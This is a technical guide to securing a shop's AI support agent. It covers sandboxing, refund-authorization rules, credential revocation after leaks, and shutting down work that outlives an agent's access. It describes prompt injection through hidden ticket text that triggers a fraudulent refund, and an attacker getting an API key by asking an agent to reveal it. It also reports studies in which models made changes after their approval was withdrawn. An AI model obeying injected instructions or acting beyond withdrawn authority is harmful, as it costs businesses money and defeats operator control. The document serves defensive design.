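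One remedy is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic added a sandbox that allows reading, permits writing only in the working folder and blocks the network by default. Claude rarely needed approval to work inside it, so the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure measures convenience, not safety, although the sandbox enforces its limits whether or not anyone is watching.

Anthropic also built an automatic mode for Claude Code, in which a classifier model decides which commands can run. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. The PocketOS deletion would fall into that category. The classifier is useful for reducing ordinary mistakes, but its miss rate is far too high for it to be the only protection for a production database. Anthropic describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox,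 not in place of one.

Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. That works for a developer watching the agent write code, but it would not work for the support agent, which may have issued a refund before anyone could interrupt it.

The shop should therefore ask a person only about unusual refunds, and give them enough information to decide. Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the person the exact operation, its arguments and the content that influenced it, and letting them change or refuse the operation. For a $120 refund, the screen might show the order, the customer's message, earlier refunds and the condition that triggered the review. Staff should approve or refuse the refund on a page that the agent cannot reach.

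The approval must also apply only to that refund. Under OpenPort, the gateway can calculate a hash from the tool, its arguments and the expected effect. If the agent later submits a different amount, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the request. An optional check lets the gateway stop if the record has changed, for example because a colleague refunded the order before someone approved the request.

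### The support agent's refund rule

The shop can now write a rule for every request that would use its refund key:

```
ALLOW the request if all of these conditions hold:
  1. It is a POST request to https://api.stripe.com/v1/refunds.
  2. It contains one charge ID, one amount above zero
     and no other fields.
  3. The charge belongs to the customer who opened the ticket.
  4. The customer paid the charge within the last 30 days.
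  5. The amount is no more than $50.
  6. The amount plus any earlier refunds is no more than
     the original charge.
  7. The agent has not already issued a refund for this ticket.
  8. The refund keeps the customer's total for the last 30 days
     within $100 and the agent's total for the day within $1,000.
```

ASK a member of staff if only condition 5 or 8 fails
and the amount is no more than $500.

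REFUSE every other request and log the condition that failed.
```

The harness attaches the ticket number to the session before the model reads the ticket. The proxy gets the customer, the payment date and earlier refunds from order records that the agent cannot edit.

| Request | Result | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer reports that a $10 lamp arrived broken. The agent requests $10 on that customer's charge from last week. | Allowed | Yes |
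| A ticket contains a hidden instruction to refund another customer's $40 order. The agent requests $40 on that charge. | Refused under condition 3 | Yes |
| A customer asks how to clean a $45 kettle bought last week. Hidden text in the ticket claims that a manager has approved a refund. The agent requests $45. | Allowed | No |

The kettle refund meets all eight conditions. For example, the charge is the customer's own, the purchase is recent and the amount is below the limit. But the refund should be refused because nothing was wrong with the kettle, and the conditions cover only the request and the order.

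The shop could require that the courier has reported damage or the warehouse has received the item back. This would stop the kettle refund, but it would also make the customer with the broken lamp wait. As a compromise, the shop could require this evidence only for items above $20 and accept some losses on cheaper ones.

Until then, the totals in condition 8 limit the damage. One customer can get at most $100 in 30 days without staff seeing the request. Someone with many accounts could still take up to $1,000 a day, and honest customers would then have to wait for staff approval too. The proxy's log would list these refunds as ordinary successes, so someone at the shop should compare a sample of refunds with the original tickets every day.

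## Revoking a credential after a leak or a failure

When the shop compares refunds with tickets, it may find payments that nobody can explain, or a scanner may find one of the shop's keys in public code. Someone then has to revoke the credential, which means invalidating it before it expires. The damage depends largely on how long this takes. At METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, revocation took about three weeks.

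### The METR key theft

METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. The researcher had deliberately made the machine reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The app on it, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login and left the app open to anyone for several days. The machine held an API key for the account METR uses for publicly available models.

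METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly registered websites for names connected with language models or agents. The attacker got the API key by asking an agent to reveal it, then added an SSH key to the machine so they could return. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR found no sign that the attacker had stolen anything beyond the one API key.

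METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff often run very large evaluations and were used to odd rate-limit errors, many of them spurious. Its usage dashboard did not show every user the data on rate-limited requests. METR also wasn't paying for the credits, so spending had no natural limit, and it could not set one on that kind of key.

When staff realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine. METR immediately revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the machine, saved an image of it, and rotated every credential it held. METR also imaged and wiped the researcher's laptop and alerted the AI company concerned. Calif, METR's security consultant, then checked the findings and made its own assessment.

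Replacing only the stolen API key would not have been enough, because the attacker's SSH key still opened the machine and the attacker could have taken the new API key from the same place. Google Cloud similarly warns in its guide to compromised credentials that an attacker who still controls a developer's computer may copy the new tokens as soon as the developer signs in again.

METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside machines, and it reviews the security of any app that a researcher wants to make public. It added spending alerts to keys where it could, reduced false alarms, and began monitoring for unusual key use. These alerts help only if somebody reads them. METR also made its credentials expire sooner, which limits some thefts even if nobody notices them.

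### The exposure window

A stolen copy that the thief cannot renew stops working when it expires or when revocation takes effect, whichever comes first:

```
exposure = the shorter of
           (a) remaining lifetime
           (b) detection time + decision time + propagation time
```

Detection time runs from the theft until someone notices it. Decision time is how long people then take to order the revocation, and propagation time is how long the service takes to reject the credential on all its servers.

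A deleted credential can keep working for several minutes. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon) describes ten trials by the security company Aikido. In each, the testers deleted a Google API key and then sent three to five requests a second until the key stopped working. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the longest nearly 23, and the median around 16, although a message in Google's console had said that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google closed Aikido's report without fixing the delay. Google's service account keys stopped working after about five seconds, so faster revocation is possible at the same scale.

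The table compares a permanent key with a 60-minute token. Except where noted, the assumed times are three weeks for detection, two hours for the decision and 23 minutes for propagation.

| What the thief has | What ends the access | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | Revocation | 21 days, 2 hours and 23 minutes |
| 60-minute token that the thief cannot renew | Expiry | 60 minutes at most |
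| The same token, but detection takes 10 minutes, the decision 5 and propagation 1 | Revocation | 16 minutes |
| 60-minute tokens that the thief can renew | Revocation of the right to renew, then expiry of the last token | Up to 21 days, 3 hours and 23 minutes |

The incident at METR cost $600,000 over three weeks, an average of about $1,200 an hour. At that rate, a stolen 60-minute token would have cost about $1,200, though a thief who knew it would expire might have spent faster.

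The last row shows a case where a short token lifetime doesn't help. The METR attacker could get back into the machine where the agents ran, so if that machine had fetched a new token every hour, the attacker could have collected each one. Short-lived tokens can also keep working slightly longer after revocation than a permanent key would, because some services accept the last token until it expires. A token's lifetime matters only once the operator has taken away the agent's ability to obtain new ones.

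Revoking a credential can only prevent later calls, because no revocation is fast enough to stop a single destructive one. Railway deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, before anyone could have read an alert. Protection against the first call has to come from narrow permissions, required approval or a delay before the deletion takes effect.

### How a service learns that a token is no longer valid

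*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to revoke an OAuth token:

1. The program sends the token to a revocation address at the authorization server, along with its own credentials.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to that program and refuses the request if it did not.
3. The server invalidates the token and, depending on its policy, related tokens as well.
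4. It replies with status code 200.

The server returns 200 both when it revokes a token and when it does not recognise one, so a responder who pastes the wrong token may think they have revoked the right one. A 503 reply means that the token still exists and the program should try again later.

The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. The shop should therefore revoke the email tool's refresh token first, so that it can't be used to get new access tokens. If the server can revoke access tokens, the server should then revoke those from the same grant. Revoking an access token first is riskier because the server may leave the refresh token working. Google's servers revoke both, whichever one the responder submits.

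How quickly a revoked access token stops working depends on how the service checks it. Some tokens only refer to a record at the authorization server, so the service must query that server to validate them, a process called token introspection. The first query after a revocation will show that the token is no longer valid. Each check requires an extra request, and a service that caches results to save time may keep accepting a revoked token until it queries the server again.

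Other tokens contain everything the service needs to check them, including a signature and an expiry time, so it doesn't have to contact the authorization server. This is fast, but the service will accept a revoked token until it expires unless it receives separate notice of the revocation.

When a token cannot be revoked, cloud providers let customers block the account behind it. Google Cloud's service account tokens, for example, cannot be revoked and last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended them. Google Cloud tells customers to disable the account or add a policy that denies it access. They must then wait for the stolen token to expire before lifting the block, or the token will work again.

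AWS's temporary credentials also stay valid until they expire, but AWS checks their permissions at every request, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can therefore add a rule that denies everything to sessions begun before a certain time. This cuts off everyone using the role, including legitimate users, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. The rule doesn't affect sessions that begin more than about 30 seconds after the administrator acts, so a compromised agent that can still request the role can start a new session and regain access.

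### Passing the news between services

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one service to notify others of a revocation. The OpenID Foundation approved the final version on 2 September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page. A transmitter, such as the company's login system, sends signed messages to receivers at other services, and the receivers can also collect them. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines what the messages mean. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. A service that checks tokens offline can use such an event to reject a token before it expires.

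A service may receive a revocation without enforcing it everywhere. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and eight gateways that controlled agents' access to tools. Two receivers passed revocations on to four gateways each, but the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation. The gateways behind the blocked connection kept accepting the old permission, and 112 of 225 calls still changed files or database records, compared with none when the connection worked.

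The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in another 30 on a separate set of machines. The test shows that revocation can fail completely at some gateways even when the delivery report shows success. The researchers did not measure how often such a fault occurs in practice. Half of the calls got through because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the gateways they cut off, so that share is not an estimate for a typical revocation.

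Liu and colleagues also let an agent choose its own calls after the revocation. When the gateways had applied the revocation, they refused all 31 attempted calls. When the revocation message reached the receivers but not the gateways, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes.

The paper proposes that operators follow a revocation through six stages:

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
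| C1 | The transmitter has queued the message |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the permission |
| C5 | No forbidden change has occurred at any gateway during a set period |

The operator has to check C5 where changes would appear, such as in the payments account, instead of relying on the gateway's reply. Even then, the result covers only the gateways, calls and period the operator watched, so a forgotten ninth gateway could still accept the token.

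### Delegated tokens

Revocation gets harder when agents pass authority to one another. Suppose the support agent asks a courier agent to trace a parcel, and the courier agent asks a third agent to read the warehouse records. With some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, each agent can make a narrower copy of its own token without contacting the issuer. The issuer may have no record of these copies, and the warehouse service can check a copy offline. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved. If the shop revokes the support agent's access, it has no clear, immediate way to cancel every token further down the chain.

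Token exchange avoids this problem, because the central server that issues every token knows which ones came from the support agent. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, think that an online check is worth the delay in most cases. For systems that want to avoid a central service, they suggest three other designs:

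| Design | When a revoked token stops working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that last about five minutes | When the agent next tries to refresh it | Frequent refreshes |
| Each token refers to its parent, and the service checks the whole chain | At the next request | More delay as the chain gets longer |
| A published cryptographic value, called an accumulator, that the service uses to check that a token is still valid | At the next check after the issuer updates the value | Complicated cryptography |

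In another approach, similar to a heartbeat, the parent agent regularly proves that it is still active, and its sub-agents lose their authority when the proofs stop. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that this limits how long a sub-agent can outlive its parent's access, if the assumptions about timing and keys hold. Some protocols leave revocation out for now. The first version of *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour.

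A sub-agent may also have more than one parent. In an example from *VERA* (2026), a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise the same task agent. If the company revokes the billing agent's grant, the task agent should lose its billing access but keep working on the schedule. Disabling the task agent would be simpler and safer in an emergency, but it would needlessly interrupt the scheduling work.

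The shop can avoid most of this by giving sub-agents no tokens for outside services. Each sub-agent can instead send its requests through the same proxy as the support agent, under its own identity, so the shop can block any sub-agent at the proxy.

### Why owners leave leaked keys working

Many owners never revoke a leaked credential. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked. A year earlier the figure had been nearly 70%, so owners had disabled only a small share that year. GitGuardian also found that 66% of secrets from 2023 were still valid, as were 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025.

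Checking whether a key still works is simple, because the service either accepts it or rejects it. But the figures do not measure how much harm the working keys could do. Some may give access only to an abandoned test account, and GitGuardian points out that a working credential is not necessarily dangerous.

Teams delay mainly because they fear breaking something. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article written from GitGuardian's point of view, describes a security engineer who can see that a leaked key works but not which programs depend on it. The developers who know are busy, and an alert with only a file path and a type of secret tends to sit in their backlog. In a large company, the people who watch the code, manage the identities and run the vault may each have only part of the information needed.

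It is reasonable to fear that revoking a credential will break something. GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* warns that scripts and automated processes stop working when a user revokes the tokens they depend on. The decision has been less drastic since August 2026, when, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026), administrators became able to revoke one type of credential, such as SSH keys, and leave a user's others alone.

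The Hacker News article advises owners to issue a replacement, put it in the vault, switch every program to it, watch for errors, and only then revoke the original. That order is right for routine rotation but too slow for a key that strangers can see. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, recounts a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked application secret, used it to sign in, and began taking data from the victim's key vault five minutes after the search started.

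The shop should therefore revoke a leaked payments key at once. Customers would wait an hour or two for refunds, but that does far less harm than letting a thief issue them. Revoking first would be wrong only if the outage could do more harm than the thief, for example if the key kept medical equipment running. The shop can identify such cases in advance from its earlier inventory of the programs that use each credential. GitGuardian's *How to reduce time to revoke for exposed credentials* recommends written instructions for each provider, including the names of the people who can approve a revocation.

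Some providers act on a leak without waiting for the credential's owner to decide. By default, Google Cloud disables a service account key when it detects that the key has leaked, and notifies the owners.

### What a central proxy makes easier

With a credential proxy, the shop can either block the agent, by turning off the rules that let the agent's requests through, or revoke the key at Stripe. If the agent has issued foolish refunds but nobody has copied the key, blocking the agent is enough, and other programs can go on using the key. If somebody has copied the key, blocking the agent doesn't stop the thief, who can send requests straight to Stripe. Restricting the key to the proxy's network address would make the copy useless elsewhere.

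The proxy also makes rotation faster. Because the sandboxes hold only placeholders, the shop changes the key once, in the vault, without restarting or updating any agent. The log shows which sessions used the old key and when. If a service offers only permanent API keys, the proxy can give each agent a short-lived token and exchange it for the real key, as South recommends for older systems. The shop can then revoke one agent's token even though the service has no such feature.

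Only programs that use the proxy get these advantages. The nightly sales report connects to the database directly, so it still needs the new password separately. A proxy may also keep the old key in memory after the key in the vault has changed. A shop with several proxies should therefore check each one, for the same reason Liu and colleagues checked every gateway.

### The procedure for the support agent

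The shop can follow these steps if a credential leaks or an agent misbehaves. One person on duty should be allowed to carry out the first three without asking anyone.

1. Start when a clear trigger occurs. Suitable triggers include an attempt to use a dummy credential, a key in public code, a warning from a provider, requests from an unfamiliar network address, spending above a set limit, and refunds that match no valid complaint. The duty person should not wait for proof of theft.

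2. Block the agent at the proxy and stop the harness from starting new sessions. If only the refunds look wrong, block only the refund key and the database account that makes changes. Work that is already queued or running may need separate attention.

3. Revoke the credential at the service if anyone could have copied it. For the email tool, revoke the refresh token before the access token. For a cloud identity, remove the agent's ability to request new tokens, then block the existing ones. Disable an account in preference to deleting it, because investigators may need to examine it.

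4. Preserve the evidence. Save the ticket, the session log, the proxy's log and the service's own records somewhere the agent cannot write. Save an image of the sandbox before anyone deletes or rebuilds it, as METR did with its researcher's machine. Restrict access to these copies, since they may contain working secrets and the text that manipulated the agent.

5. Find out how the credential got out and what the intruder left behind. Google Cloud advises searching the logs for everything the compromised identity did, and for any new keys, user accounts or SSH keys. An intruder who has created another way in will not be affected by the loss of the original credential.

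6. Rotate every credential that the intruder could have read, not only the one that showed signs of misuse. Create each replacement with the narrowest permissions that work, store it in the vault and update the programs that do not use the proxy. Do this from a clean machine.

7. Confirm that the service refuses the old credential. Send a harmless request, such as reading a test charge, directly to the service, because the proxy would add the new key and the request would succeed. Check that the error means the credential is invalid and not merely that it lacks permission.

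8. Restore access in stages. Begin with reading tickets and orders, then allow refunds with staff approval, and return to automatic refunds once the cause is fixed. Do not re-enable a blocked account until every token issued before the block has expired.

A single refusal in step 7 is weak evidence that the key has stopped working. One minute after a Google API key was deleted, Leon saw servers accept 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. At a 5% acceptance rate, twenty test requests in a row would all fail about 36% of the time, even though the key still worked. Leon recommends treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation and watching for successful requests during that time. Rejected requests are less useful to watch because Google's usage graph groups attempts with all deleted keys under one label.

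The shop should also write down when the leak began, when someone noticed it, when the duty person acted and when the last request with the old key succeeded. The gaps between these times are the detection, decision and propagation delays. If detection took three weeks and the decision ten minutes, as could easily happen, a better spending alert will help far more than a faster way to revoke keys.

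## Stopping work that continues after revocation

Blocking the support agent and revoking its keys prevents new requests, but the agent may already have handed work to other systems. An email may be waiting in a queue, or Stripe may be processing a refund that it accepted a second before the key stopped working. This work can continue without the agent's process, and often without a valid token.

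Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that revocation can prevent less as an operation advances. If a shop cuts off an agent's access to customer records, the agent can't read any more of them, but it keeps the copies it already has. Once the agent has submitted a request, only the service carrying it out can still prevent the result.

| Work already under way | Why it continues | What might stop it |
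|---|---|---|
| Queued message | A separate worker collects it later, often with its own credential | A check that refuses messages created under the old grant |
| Scheduled job or automatic retry | A scheduler starts it without the agent | Deleting the schedule and dealing with any run that has started |
| Delegated token | Another agent holds it | Revoking it separately, or waiting for it to expire |
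| Reservation | A service has set aside stock or money and is waiting for confirmation | Releasing the reservation or blocking the confirmation |
| Accepted operation | The service checked the agent's authority at the start and does not check again | The service's own cancel function, if it has one and there is still time |

### Three stop signals and a late change

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a task that can still have effects after it appears to have ended. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation at an outside service. The operator then cancels the task, receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can use it to turn the reservation into a real change. At the shop, the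 reservation might be a replacement lamp set aside in the warehouse, and the message might be an instruction to ship it.

A successful cancellation reply, a revoked token and an exited process are accurate signals, but each covers only part of the task. Under MCP and A2A (a protocol for communication between agents), cancellation is a request that the other side tries to honour, so a successful reply doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Tokens derived from a revoked token may still work, and a process can exit after passing its work to another machine. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that cancellation and timeouts in widely used agent frameworks don't guarantee that side effects stop.

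Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, demonstrated late changes in real infrastructure software. The tests covered Kafka and NATS, which pass messages between programs, and Kubernetes, which manages containers. In each trial, Santos-Grueiro paused a piece of authorised work, waited for a sign that the authority or the work had ended, and then let the work resume.

| System | Sign that seemed to end the matter | Late changes | Late changes after a repair |
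|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka | Every server had applied the removal of the permission | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NATS | The queue reported no stored or pending messages | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kubernetes | The permission behind an admitted request no longer existed | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

These counts do not measure how often late changes happen in ordinary use, because Santos-Grueiro deliberately delayed the work. In practice the gap may last only milliseconds. The Kafka repair is still a useful model. It blocks new use of the old permission and reports that the revocation is complete only after earlier requests finish, which delays the report but lets the operator rely on it.

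### Retiring a grant across several services

Zhu and Wang's protocol extends this idea to a task spread over many services. It starts from the root grant, the original permission from which the agent's other permissions derive. For the support agent, this is the shop's decision to let it handle tickets.

1. Retire the root grant. A central ledger records that the current version of the grant has ended. It also fixes a list of every service, queue and worker that the grant could reach, and of every message then in transit under it.

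2. Block new authority. In the same step, the ledger stops anyone from issuing, delegating, renewing or widening permissions under the old version. Permissions issued earlier still work at this point.

3. Place a barrier at each service. A barrier is a check at the last point where the service can refuse a change, and it rejects anything that relies on the old version. Barriers take effect at different times, so each service uses its own log to sort requests. Changes accepted before the barrier get a receipt, and the service refuses later ones.

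4. Account for messages in transit. Each message has a unique identifier, and the sender's record must match exactly one outcome at the other end: accepted, refused or expired. Otherwise the sending service could correctly report that it had finished and the receiving service that it had no work, while a message was travelling between them.

5. Decide whether the work has stopped. A separate verifier combines the services' reports and gives one of three answers.

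| Answer | When the verifier gives it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every listed service has a barrier, and the reports account for every job and message | Rely on there being no new changes under the old grant |
| Not stopped | The evidence shows a live job, an unmatched message or a change accepted after a barrier | Close the work or move it to another valid grant |
| Unknown | A report is missing, out of date or contradictory | Obtain the missing evidence or isolate the service |

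If one service reports a live job and another sends no report, the answer is "not stopped", because the missing report doesn't change the fact that a job is known to be live.

The operator must never treat "unknown" as "stopped". Suppose a courier's system can neither list its pending jobs nor block them. The operator sees the same evidence whether no work is left or a job will ship a parcel tomorrow, so a rule that answered "stopped" would be wrong in the second case. Waiting an hour doesn't help, since the job may be set for later, and neither does an assurance from the agent. A single service that reveals too little can therefore prevent the operator from ever getting a "stopped" answer, but a false "stopped" is worse because it could lead the shop to restore access while an intruder's job is still waiting to run.

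### What the tests support

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on a local simulation, and all produced the expected outcome. In the central cases, a worker process had already scheduled a change when the controller intervened. The worker acknowledged the cancellation but attempted the change anyway.

| Controls in place | What happened to the late change |
|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
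| Cancellation and a retired root grant, but no barrier | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, a retired root grant and a barrier | Refused in 2 of 2 |
| The same, after the ledger restarted | Refused in 1 of 1 |
| The same, with a process that had loaded the old permissions earlier | Refused in 1 of 1 |

The second row shows that the barrier was needed, since retiring the grant alone did not stop a change that the worker had already scheduled. In two other cases, where evidence was missing, the verifier correctly returned "unknown". A separately written checker confirmed all 17 outcomes and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide errors.

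The small numbers matter little because the program follows fixed rules and should give the same result each time. A bigger weakness is that Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves and used no real outside service. The tests support the design's logic but don't show that a payments company or a helpdesk could use it in practice.

The design also has three limits. First, the operator has to register every path by which work could continue. If the shop forgets a queue, the verifier could report "stopped" while that queue still sends messages. Second, each service has to enforce a barrier and report its pending work accurately. The shop cannot install a barrier inside Stripe, so its proxy has to serve as the barrier for refunds, which works only if no other program can use the refund key on the agent's behalf. Third, the protocol does not undo changes accepted before a barrier. Offsetting them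 requires a separate compensating action.

### Shared work that another grant supports

An operator can also make the opposite mistake and disable a shared agent that is still needed under another grant. At the shop, the support agent and the returns department might both use the same courier agent. After the support agent's grant ended, the returns department would still need the courier agent to trace parcels.

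*VERA* offers a precise rule for such cases. It treats each grant as an arrow from the giver to the receiver, starting from the people or systems whose authority comes from nobody else. After a withdrawal, an agent loses its authority only if no remaining chain of arrows reaches it:

```
agents to cut off = agents reachable before the withdrawal
                    minus agents still reachable afterwards
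```

The paper tested the rule on recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, an agent framework. In each of 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had a second valid grant, the rule kept the agent running, while disabling everything below the withdrawn grant stopped it. The result follows almost directly from the two definitions, so the test mainly confirms that a program can apply the rule to signed records of real workflow runs.

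In the same test, when a company revoked only the agents it managed itself, it missed agents in all 880 cases where the lost authority extended to another company's agents.

A program also has to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. If the shop withdraws both grants to the courier agent, a program that checks each withdrawal separately will find that the other grant still supports the agent, and will leave it running. In simulations with random networks of agents, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

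The rule assumes that either grant is enough. Some work needs both and should stop when either ends. For example, an exceptional refund might require approval from both support and finance. Zhu and Wang's protocol handles this by recording which combinations of grants are sufficient and which combination each job is using.

A second grant shouldn't automatically cover a job that began under the first. Otherwise, the courier agent could finish a shipment for the support agent under the returns department's authority without anyone having checked that the department's grant allowed it. Zhu and Wang require a new decision for each remaining job. The job must not change, and the switch to the second grant must be recorded.

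*DelegateGuard* (2026) uses a simpler rule: the system refuses an action if any grant above it in its chain has been revoked. It does this because a queued worker may start after the task that created it has been cancelled. The rule works well for a job with a single chain of grants. For a shared agent, it should apply to each job's chain, not to the agent as a whole.

### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

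A service can check authority before every change, not only during a shutdown. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes making the check and the change a single indivisible step. Otherwise, authority could be revoked between the two. For example, an owner might withdraw approval for a software release after an agent has prepared it. A check that the software hasn't changed would still pass, and the release would go out.

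The facts that justify a change must also belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund and the order then changes. A second manager approves a refund for the changed order but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks each fact separately might find an active approval (the first) and an approval for the current version of the order (the second), even though no active approval covers the current version.

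Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the owner's approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a condition. Without notice, the models made an unauthorised change in 69% to 94% of runs, depending on the model. The count for Claude Fable 5 excludes runs that its provider refused. A timely notice reduced this to one run in 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol and to none for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It helped two smaller models less. Notices are worth sending, but they cannot replace the check, because an owner may withdraw approval after the agent last looks.

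In a separate coding test, three models tried to publish code after the owner had silently withdrawn approval for production. The service accepted all 12 attempts when it checked only the state of the code and, as the design guarantees, none when it also checked the approval as part of publishing. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a staging system for which they had separate approval, as instructed. A refusal therefore need not end a task if the agent has a permitted alternative. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

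The check is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. The approval service can issue a single-use reservation for that exact change, which the other service uses up as it acts. If the owner withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation remains usable until it expires. A short lifetime reduces this delay but can block legitimate work. In one test with a 100-millisecond limit, almost no changes went through because the client program alone took a median of 342 milliseconds to use the reservation. Running each worker as a separate process cut that time to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of changes to separate records then succeeded.

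The shop can build its database tool to check the agent's grant and update the customer's record in one transaction, if both are in the same database. For refunds, the proxy can check the grant just before it sends the request, but it cannot include Stripe in the same transaction, so a refund sent just before the block may still go through.

### A shutdown checklist for the support agent

The shop should draw up this checklist before an incident and update it whenever the agent gains a tool. After blocking the agent and revoking its credentials, the person on duty can work through the checklist, marking each row "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown". The shutdown is complete only when every row is marked "stopped".

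Saved approvals need their own row because they can outlast the task they were meant for. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) reports that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a saved approval rule stays in force in later sessions and other projects.

| What to check | What to do | Evidence that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| New authority | Retire the agent's root grant and block new and renewed tokens | A test request for a token fails |
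| Sessions, sub-agents and scripts | End them, including scripts still running in sandboxes | No process remains, and every proxy refuses their identities |
| Refunds | Block the refund rule at every proxy, then wait for requests already sent | Every request in the proxy log has a final result at Stripe |
| Database changes | Disable the account that makes changes and close its connections | A test update fails, and no transaction is open |
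| Email | Pause the outgoing queue and hold the agent's messages | The queue and the mail provider's log account for every message |
| Scheduled jobs and retries | Delete those the agent created and find any that have started | The scheduler lists none, and every started run has a final result |
| Delegated tokens | Revoke each one where it was issued | Every service that accepted the token now refuses it |
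| Reservations | Release them, or block their confirmation | The service lists them as released or refuses a confirmation |
| Saved approvals | Delete rules that let the agent act without asking | A new test session asks for approval |
| Shared agents | Look for another valid grant and make a fresh decision on each remaining job | Each continuing job has a record of the grant that now supports it |

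Suppose every row says "stopped" except the one for refunds, which says "unknown" because the request to refund the $10 lamp timed out. Zhou and Zhang advise treating such an operation as one that may have happened, so nobody should send the request again, and the $10 should still count towards the agent's daily limit. If the duty person finds the completed refund in Stripe's records, the row changes to "stopped". If they find none, it stays "unknown" until Stripe can confirm that it never accepted the request, because the refund could still appear a minute later.

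## Recording and classifying what each tool call changes

The duty person can look up the timed-out lamp refund only if the shop has recorded which charge the agent tried to refund, for how much and when. The services' replies are a poor substitute for that record because they differ in form. Stripe returns a refund record with an ID, the database tool might report only that it changed one row, and the mail provider might reply that it has queued a message. Under the tools specification of the Model Context Protocol, a tool can return free text or structured data, and the tool's author doesn't have to describe the structure in advance. Only 234 of the 1,856 MCP tools examined in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) came with a description of their output structure.

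The shop can deal with this by normalising side effects, which means recording every call as an "effect record" with the same fields, whatever the service replies. It needs these records before it can reliably hold back, retry or undo anything.

### The effect record

| Field | What it contains | Entry for the lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Tool, arguments, time, session and ticket | Refund $10, for the broken-lamp ticket |
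| Object changed | Service and identifier | The lamp charge in the shop's Stripe account |
| Earlier state | The values before the change, or where to find a copy | $10 paid, nothing refunded |
| Authority | Who acted, under which grant, rule or approval | Support agent, under the automatic refund rule |
| Receipt | The service's proof that it carried out the call | Stripe's refund ID |
| Reversal method | The action that would undo or offset the change | Ask the customer to pay $10 again |
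| Deadline | The last moment at which that action works | None |

The proxy, or a tool outside the sandbox, should write the record, because a manipulated agent could leave out its own changes. It should save the earlier state before sending the request, since that state may be gone afterwards, and add the receipt when the service replies. If a record has no receipt, the operation may still have happened, as with the timed-out refund. The record should name the credential but never contain it. The record also needs the same protection as the customer database, because the earlier states include personal data.

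The authority field may need more than one name, for example when staff make exceptional refunds through the agent. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing authorization systems usually reduce a chain of delegation to one member, typically the most recent caller.

If a ticket turns out to be fraudulent, the shop can use its number to find every refund and email that resulted from it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every side effect to the record that led to it, so that a bad record leaves a limited list of changes to repair. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any way to roll back.

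### Four classes of change

The reversal method and deadline determine how freely the agent can make a call. A simple scheme has four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Support agent's call |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up an order in the shop's database |
| Reversible | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | Changing the notes in a customer's record |
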